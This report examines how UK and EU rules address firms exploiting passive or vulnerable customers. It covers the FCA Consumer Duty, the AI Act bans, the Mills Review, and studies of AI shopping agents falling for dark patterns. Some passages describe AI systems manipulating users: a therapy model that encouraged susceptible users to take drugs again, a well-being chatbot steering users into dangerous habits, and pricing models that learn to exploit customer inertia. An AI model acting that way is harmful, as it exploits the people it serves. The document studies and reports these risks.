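Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* also requires them to monitor the outcomes those customers get. Its *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* adds that firms must identify groups who are not getting good outcomes and understand why.

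This duty covers ordinary inertia because it protects every retail customer. An insurer can't overlook people who have auto-renewed for ten years just because they are healthy and solvent. One example of bad faith in the FCA's rulebook is exploiting customers' behavioural biases to create demand for a product.

But the duty doesn't prescribe particular tests. How often a firm must monitor and what information it must collect depend on factors such as its type and its role in selling the product. An insurer might study complaints and call waiting times without checking which customers a model update earns money from, but it would then have to persuade the FCA that this was enough.

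The FCA reviewed responses from 725 firms and concluded that firms found it hard to monitor outcomes for vulnerable customers, underestimated how thorough the monitoring had to be, or chose to monitor only readily available data, according to Health & Protection. Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers* reports that most firms in the FCA's multi-firm work could not show that they monitored these outcomes effectively and acted on them. TLT's *FCA raises the bar on Consumer Duty outcomes monitoring* reports that some smaller firms relied largely on their experience of dealing with customers. That approach works badly for passive customers, because they rarely get in touch.

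These are criticisms from a supervisor, not penalties. The duty is also limited to financial services, so it doesn't apply to video feeds, companion apps or delivery memberships.

### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The EU's AI Act bans some exploitation outright. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Commission sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

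1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. This has the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban does not require intent, so it can cover systems that learn to exploit people without being told to. The main obstacle is the second condition, which limits the ban to listed groups. A comfortably-off homeowner who forgets to shop around belongs to none of them. Debt or temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation, but the European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it. The ban also doesn't cover systems that target people by broad variables such as phone brand, city size or how much they travel.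 A pricing model that infers inertia from hundreds of such inputs would probably fall outside it.

The third condition is hard to apply to price walking, because a passive customer who accepts a higher price is doing what she would have done anyway. Even so, the Commission's examples include certain insurance pricing that exploits people's economic situation and charges those on lower incomes more for the same cover. This suggests that the Commission reads "distortion" broadly, though the courts have the final say.

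The fourth condition excludes most small losses. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it accumulates, so £10 a month taken from a million people is not automatically trivial. But each person must still suffer a material and significant effect, which a forgotten subscription would seldom cause.

A related ban covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it protects everyone. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and steers them into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. If significant harm is reasonably likely and the provider has not taken appropriate preventive measures, the chatbot breaks the law even if nobody intended the result. The therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged susceptible users to take drugs again, would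 probably fall under this ban if a company released it.

Both bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A newer ban in the same article of the Act carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The same maximum applies to the two older bans.

### Platform data and outside evaluators

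The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to explicitly requiring companies to look for optimisers that exploit users. Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create and pay for an independent audit. Those risks include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and damage to consumer protection.

The Act isn't limited to vulnerable groups, so it can cover adults who scroll for longer than they meant to, provided the harm is serious and widespread. The Commission has used it against addictive design. Insurers and most companion apps fall outside these rules.

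Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data from these platforms to study such risks. They must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. With this access, researchers could check whether most of the extra viewing time after a change to a feed came from people who had tried to stop watching. Platforms must also give researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so.

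Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI labs, not the treatment of consumers (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

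Private evaluators get access mostly through agreements with developers. Many leading developers have signed the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate against evaluators who publish findings responsibly.

The risks they must assess include harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A popular assistant that gives worse advice to a susceptible 2% of its users might fit that definition. But the Code doesn't require anyone to test whether passive or vulnerable customers get a worse deal, and it doesn't apply to an insurer's pricing model.

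### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Testing a system can expose a firm to liability because of what the firm learns. The European Commission doesn't automatically treat accidental bias against poorer people as exploitation, but it does if the firm knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, and doesn't correct it. Internal research can also be used as evidence, as Amazon's was in the FTC's case against the company.

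Suppose a hidden surcharge earns a firm £5 million a year, and an outsider has a 10% chance of discovering it each year. The penalty is £10 million if the firm didn't know about the surcharge and £30 million if it did.

| The firm's choice | Profit from surcharge | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | £5 million | £1 million | £4 million |
| Tests and keeps the surcharge | £5 million | £3 million | £2 million |
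| Tests and removes the surcharge | £0 | £0 | £0 |

A firm that cared only about profit would not test. Punishing deliberate ignorance as severely as knowledge would cut the gain from not testing to £2 million, but that is still more than the firm would get by removing the surcharge. Removing the surcharge becomes more profitable only when the chance of discovery exceeds one in six. A duty to test therefore works only if a regulator or researchers can find what the firm left unexamined.

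Not knowing about a harm is already a poor legal defence. Under the Consumer Duty, failing to monitor is itself a breach. For the AI Act's bans, the Commission asks whether a firm could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and it lists prior testing as one way to reduce the risk. Firms also have a commercial reason to test, because a surcharge found after three months costs far less to refund than one found after five years.

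The FCA found that some firms monitor only readily available data. This could be deliberate avoidance, but it could also be because the firms found the work expensive or didn't know how to do it.

### The Mills Review

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) warns that firms could use AI to learn which prompts, defaults and obstacles work best on each customer, and adapt them in real time. Such steering could be more precise and harder to detect than today's dark patterns.

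It would also weaken some of the tests, because a cancellation page that adapts to each customer's habits may look fair to a tester with a new account. The firm would still have the records if it kept a copy of what it showed each person.

Mills proposes that the FCA use AI in its own supervision. Firms would supply structured data on outcomes, and AI tools would look for patterns across firms in near real time, including in prices and complaints. Human supervisors would decide how to respond. The FCA could then routinely run the kind of analysis it did in its insurance study. It could also detect a change in a widely used model that any single firm would think too small to investigate.

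But average prices would not be enough for this. As in that study, the FCA would need expected costs and signs of passivity for individual customers. Mills also recommends that the FCA develop its own ability to assess AI models instead of relying on firms' assessments. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt these recommendations.

The most hopeful part of the review is about customers' own agents. An agent could watch for renewals, compare the market and switch its owner to a better product within limits the owner had set. People would then get good results without constant attention. An independent agent might also filter out manipulative prompts, but a bank or insurer that supplied the agent would have an incentive to steer customers towards its own products.

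Demand for AI in personal finance is uneven. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the review, 20% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that acted on its own within pre-set goals. Another 24% said that nothing would encourage them to use AI to manage their money, and these people were generally older and on lower incomes. Only 8% of those who had shopped for or switched home insurance in the past year had used AI to help.

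### How agents cope with dark patterns

Agents don't procrastinate, but manipulative websites can still steer them. *DECEPTICON* tested agents on 700 web tasks, each containing a dark pattern. On the 600 generated tasks, the patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. Without the patterns, the agents completed almost every task.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found that agents and people were about equally vulnerable to dark patterns. The researchers inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into 55 real shopping and service websites, then gave tasks to five agents and to 29 people who believed they were in an ordinary shopping study. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The human participants were young, well-educated and frequent online shoppers, so the agents may compare better with typical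 shoppers.

The agents' specific weaknesses matter more here than the averages. In the study by Guo and colleagues, agents avoided preselected options only 13% to 37% of the time, compared with 44% for people. An agent that leaves a box ticked because the website ticked it reproduces its owner's inertia. In *DECEPTICON*, obstruction, which includes making it hard to leave a service, worked against agents in 86% to 100% of tasks and against people in 44%.

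Warning agents about dark patterns helps only somewhat. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents with three language models, and a single dark pattern succeeded against them 41% of the time on average. Step-by-step instructions for avoiding the pattern reduced this by only about 32%. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) inflated the checkout total by 20%. An agent running on GPT-5.1 consistently missed such changes, even when told to check the total and stop if it looked wrong.

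Newer models do better in some settings. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and ran each shopping task twice, with the same products and prices. One version was neutral, and the other used eight kinds of steering, such as sponsored listings and late fees, to favour products that were not the best for the user. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of steered ones.

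More capable models and more reasoning both helped agents resist steering, whereas *DECEPTICON* had found that both made agents easier to manipulate. In the general shopping tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of steered runs with little reasoning and 90% with a lot. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, its success rate fell from 90% without steering to zero with it. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped at the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product.

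Li and colleagues then made the agent fix its owner's aims before browsing and check its decision before buying, which raised its success in the large catalogue to 80%. The same procedure raised the success of a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to only 4.2% on an easier set of tasks. This result gives some support to Mills's concern about a two-tier market in which people who can pay for better AI get better deals.

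An agent in these marketplaces fails if it buys the second-best laptop. But someone who has overpaid for home insurance for ten years would gain from even the second-best policy. None of these experiments compares an agent with a customer who does nothing, so they don't show whether an imperfect agent would leave passive people better off.

Agents could also make things worse for people who don't use them. Suppose an insurer has 50 passive customers and 50 shoppers, and 40 of the shoppers start using agents that the insurer can recognise. Of the 60 customers without an agent, 83% are passive. The insurer no longer needs a retention model to find people who will accept a higher price, because most customers without an agent will.
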